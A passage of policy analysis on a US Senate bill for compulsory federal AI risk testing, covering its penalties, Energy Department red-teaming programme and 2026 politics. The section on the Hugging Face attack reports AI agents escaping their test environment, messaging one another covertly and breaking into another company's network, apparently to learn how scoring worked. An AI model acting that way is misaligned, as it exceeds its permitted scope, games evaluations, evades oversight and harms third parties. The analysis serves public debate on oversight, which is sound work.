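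The bill sets no maximum penalty, so a court could impose much more than the minimum, and a large company would have other reasons to avoid openly breaking federal law. The minimum would be far harsher for a start-up. One with annual sales of $10 million would owe more than a year's revenue after eleven days.

Only the federal government could enforce the bill. It gives injured people no right to sue and state attorneys general no role, which is unusual for these two senators. Private lawsuits would suit the bill poorly, since nobody is directly injured when a company refuses to hand over its code, and the senators were pursuing liability in other bills. But this leaves enforcement to an administration that may not want to do it.

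### The Energy Department's programme and its plan

The Secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the programme. The bill sets no separate starting date for developers' duties, and PolicyRisk, in an unofficial summary, reads them as applying immediately. A company could then be required to join a programme that did not yet exist. A court would probably excuse the company, but the drafters should have dealt with this.

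The programme would offer standardised, classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies, and would have to use methods at least as strong as those people use to get past a model's safeguards. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations, in which the testers presumably would not know whose model they were examining.

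The Energy Department already has some of the scientific expertise that Blumenthal wanted a regulator to have in May 2023. Biometric Update notes that the department does national security research and runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers. Blumenthal also wanted a regulator to have enough money, but Coyle points out that the bill provides no new funding. Until Congress added money through a spending bill, the department would have to pay expert red teams out of its existing budget.

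The department also lacks the independence of the body that the framework proposed, because the president can dismiss the Secretary of Energy, a cabinet member, at any time. Biometric Update expected both civil-liberties advocates and industry to question why the senators had not chosen a new independent commission. Under a president who calls the dangers of AI a hoax, the department might do only the minimum that the law required.

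Coyle's other complaint was that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing what developers gave it, including under the Freedom of Information Act. He overstates this risk, because the act already exempts trade secrets and classified information. Theft is another risk, since a copy of a leading model's weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies wherever it was kept. The department has long experience of guarding secrets, but the bill sets no security standard for the weights the department would hold.

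Blumenthal also said that the new body would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit" from AI. The bill does little to guarantee that, since it does not require the department to publish a model's results. Much of the testing would be classified, the formal reports would go to the developers, and the plan would go to Congress.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI, which the department would have to update every year. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the programme would be due by 30 May 2027 and the first plan by 24 February 2028, so the department would have about nine months of testing to draw on. The programme would end in March 2034.

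The plan would cover monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and advise whether Congress should create a new agency. The bill mentions licensing only in its requirements for this plan, in which the Secretary would have to recommend "evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". Congress would then need to pass a second law before anyone needed a licence. The Secretary could also recommend very weak requirements, and the administration would have good reason to prefer these, since its June 2026 executive order ruled out mandatory licensing.

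There is a good argument for testing first, as Anderljung and colleagues had recommended. A few years of classified testing could show which tests are reliable and what result should count as a failure, neither of which the framework addressed. On this view, the senators postponed licensing without giving it up. But the bill gives the department no temporary power to stop a release while it is learning, even if its first test finds a serious danger.

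The bill gives the department one more task, which Biometric Update calls perhaps its most controversial clause. If artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, officials must propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence as AI with all of these characteristics:

- it can work on its own for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives
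- it can match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks
- it could potentially change itself in ways that might escape human control

The clause was probably a political mistake, even though it only requires options and governments often plan for emergencies they hope never to face. A company has less reason to be candid with officials who are also studying whether the government should take it over, and opponents can quote those three words without explaining the rest of the bill.

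### The attack on Hugging Face

Ten months after the senators introduced the bill, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, the agents escaped their testing environment and compromised another organisation's network "without any instructions to take those actions".

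An independent investigation that METR published in August 2026 found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to the company's technical report. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that ten members of the House of Representatives later cited this delay of roughly a week as a reason not to rely on companies' own testing and reporting.

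The Risk Evaluation Act lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". It separately defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour intended to deceive the people who design or operate a system. The table applies the most relevant parts of the bill to the attack.

| Wording in the bill | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Operates beyond the scope its operators intended | Yes. Nobody told the agents to attack an outside company. |
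| Deviates from rules set by its operators | Yes. The agents left the test environment and communicated when they were supposed to be isolated. |
| Pursues goals different from those intended | Probably, if METR is right that they were trying to learn how the scoring worked. |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | Arguable. The agents got round their isolation, but that is not the same as disabling supervision. |
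| Scheming behaviour | Unclear. OpenAI's failure to notice does not prove that the agents tried to hide what they were doing. |
| Threatens critical infrastructure | Probably not. Hugging Face is important to developers, but the country could function without it. |

The attack was therefore a loss-of-control scenario, which the bill counts as an adverse AI incident. But the ban on deployment would not have applied, because OpenAI was using the agents itself and had not given outsiders access. An agent's escape would not have counted as deployment either, because the bill defines deployment as an action taken by the developer. The bill also does not require developers to report incidents, so OpenAI could have waited for the department to ask.

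Under the bill, if the models were above the threshold, the department could at least have asked OpenAI for the material the programme needed, and OpenAI would have had to hand it over or face daily fines. Without such a law, senators had to write letters. In September, Hawley opened an investigation and demanded details from Altman, while Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. OpenAI answered that it had already investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

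The attack supports MIRI's criticism that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use. However, the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the department could request information long before release, but only if officials know that the model exists.

Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, had a related objection. He said that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and he wanted companies to report harmful incidents so that the government could respond. The bill's annual updates to Congress are a poor substitute for such reports. In this case the harm occurred during a test before release, so an incident report would probably have been more useful to the government than another evaluation.

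The definitions also have problems. A chatbot that writes 150 words when a user asked for 100 arguably "behaves contrary to its instruction", and the bill sets no threshold for how serious a departure must be to count. Nobody would be fined for such a departure, because the definition only determines what the programme studies. But if the department counted trivial departures alongside attacks on other companies, its statistics would be meaningless.

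Other parts may be too narrow. The clause on weaponisation covers foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organisations and other adversaries of the United States government. This may not include a lone individual with a private grudge who wants to release a virus, a threat close to the one Amodei had warned about. Another clause refers to a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Read literally, the "and" means an AI system would have to damage all three before the incident counted.

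### The push for a vote in September 2026

According to PolicyRisk, the bill gained only one other sponsor in its first year, Marsha Blackburn, who joined in March 2026. The Hugging Face attack and a series of public warnings from AI company employees then drew new attention to it.

In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for a vote. They said that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do to computer infrastructure, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The second claim was well supported, since the attack had happened inside one of those evaluations. But their bill would not have required the government to supervise that evaluation, so the attack was a better argument for regulating what companies do internally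 than for passing the bill.

The timing was poor because Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

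On 29 September, executives of leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It described "layers of controls and audits" that companies should carry out themselves.

The next day Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. It took place in a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, on which Blumenthal also serves. Blumenthal dismissed the accord as unenforceable and said that companies could simply choose to stop being "morally bound", according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). He had made almost the same complaint about the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in July 2023. This time he had a bill to offer instead, and he urged his colleagues to support it, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability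 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Hawley seemed more interested in liability. He told the hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but that companies should not be able to call their products out of control and also escape responsibility for them. He also rejected proposals to exempt AI companies from antitrust law or let them help write the rules. "No to them writing the regulations," he said, according to MeriTalk. Altman had declined an invitation to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

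The witnesses gave the senators several reasons to go further than the Risk Evaluation Act. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, wanted the law to require evaluators to work inside companies while the companies develop models and use them internally. He also wanted companies to keep records of an agent's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces as it works, so investigators could trace what it did. Both ideas would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack. Neither is in the bill, although the department could request such records if a company had kept them.

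Chris Painter, METR's president, said close human supervision would not be enough because agents now work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot check what they are doing. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about models' abilities, safeguards and failures. The public would learn little from classified testing, though the government would learn more.

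Two Republicans were more worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Competition with China is a weaker objection to the Risk Evaluation Act than to licensing, because a company that cooperated could release its model without waiting for approval. The objection would be stronger if the department began using its requests to hold models back.

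The lack of a clear law also puts American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, reports that five Democratic senators complained in August about opaque standards for judging a model's risk in the administration's voluntary review system under Executive Order 14409. Gillibrand argued in her letter that such "ad hoc and unpredictable" decisions gave customers a reason to choose open-weight models from China. A statute would give companies more certainty only if it told them what testing involved and how long it would take, and the Risk Evaluation Act specifies neither.

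Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for stronger measures. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and examination of models before companies used them internally as well as before release. They also wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter laws.

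The Risk Evaluation Act does not meet all of those demands. It would make testing compulsory and leave state laws alone, but it sets no safety standard and would not require a test before internal use. In 2025 the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as a serious attempt at transparency and guardrails. The coalition's letter does not mention the bill, and after the summer's incidents the groups were asking for considerably more than it offers.

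### Two competing proposals

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could seek civil or criminal penalties if the company disobeyed. The bill would also create a senior Commerce Department official who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. This resembles Helen Toner's idea of licensing the auditors, but the bill adds the emergency power to suspend or restrict development.

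By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, along with audits of companies that use AI systems to help build new ones.

Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising the bill Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were debating a "duty of care" for AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan.

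Blumenthal would have been familiar with the duty of care, which he had used in the Kids Online Safety Act. The draft's power to block a model is also closer to the framework's licensing proposal than anything in the Risk Evaluation Act is. The draft also had an important advantage because Thune was the majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, where the Risk Evaluation Act had sat for a year. But overriding state laws would be a major concession for Blumenthal, a former state attorney general. The details of the draft came from unnamed sources and may have changed.

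### Blumenthal in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will hold 56 Senate seats from January. Blumenthal plans to chair the Veterans' Affairs Committee and the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, according to Connecticut Public's *CT's Blumenthal signals another run for Senate in 2028* (2026). Democratic rules bar a senator from chairing two full committees, but he can hold both posts because the investigations panel is a subcommittee, according to WSHU's *Democratic victories in House, Senate mean new leadership roles for CT lawmakers* (2026). He led the subcommittee when Democrats last had the majority.

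The investigations post could be useful to Blumenthal on AI because, under the present rules, its chair can issue a subpoena alone after notifying the senior member of the other party. On the Judiciary Committee, where he held his AI hearings, a chair generally needs that member's agreement or a committee vote, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Committees can change their rules in January, but if these rules stay, Blumenthal could subpoena OpenAI's security records or its messages about launch dates. The former employees did not bring internal documents of this kind to his 2024 hearing.

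Such inquiries can hurt a company long before Congress passes a law. Holland & Knight's *The Table Is Set* (2026) warns businesses of serious reputational, legal and financial consequences. It is uncertain whether Blumenthal will use the subcommittee this way. As its senior Democrat, he has recently investigated a cryptocurrency firm and held forums on immigration enforcement. After the election he talked about the cost of living, health care, corruption and holding Trump to account. Connecticut Public's *CT delegation previews agenda as blue wave swamps Congress* (2026) did not report AI among his priorities.

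He will have less control over legislation. The Risk Evaluation Act expires when the present Congress ends in January, so he and Hawley would have to reintroduce it. It would probably return to the Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell is likely to chair, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). In October she published her own plan, which includes enforceable federal safety standards and continuous independent testing (Krishnan (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*). Compulsory testing would fit well into that plan, but she may prefer to write the requirement herself.

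A united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hawley would presumably be one, but Blackburn, the bill's other Republican sponsor, is leaving the Senate. Schumer's office has promised an "ambitious AI agenda" for January, and Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV. Those are better conditions than Blumenthal had in 2023. But Trump could still veto any bill that passed, and an override would take 67 votes if every senator voted, eleven more than the Democrats will have.

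Blumenthal does not appear to have renewed his call for licensing in 2026, or to have withdrawn it. He was reported as asking for compulsory federal testing when he introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, and again when he promoted it at the September hearing. If the bill became law in 2027, the Energy Department's recommendations on licensing would reach Congress in 2028, the year he has suggested he will run again.
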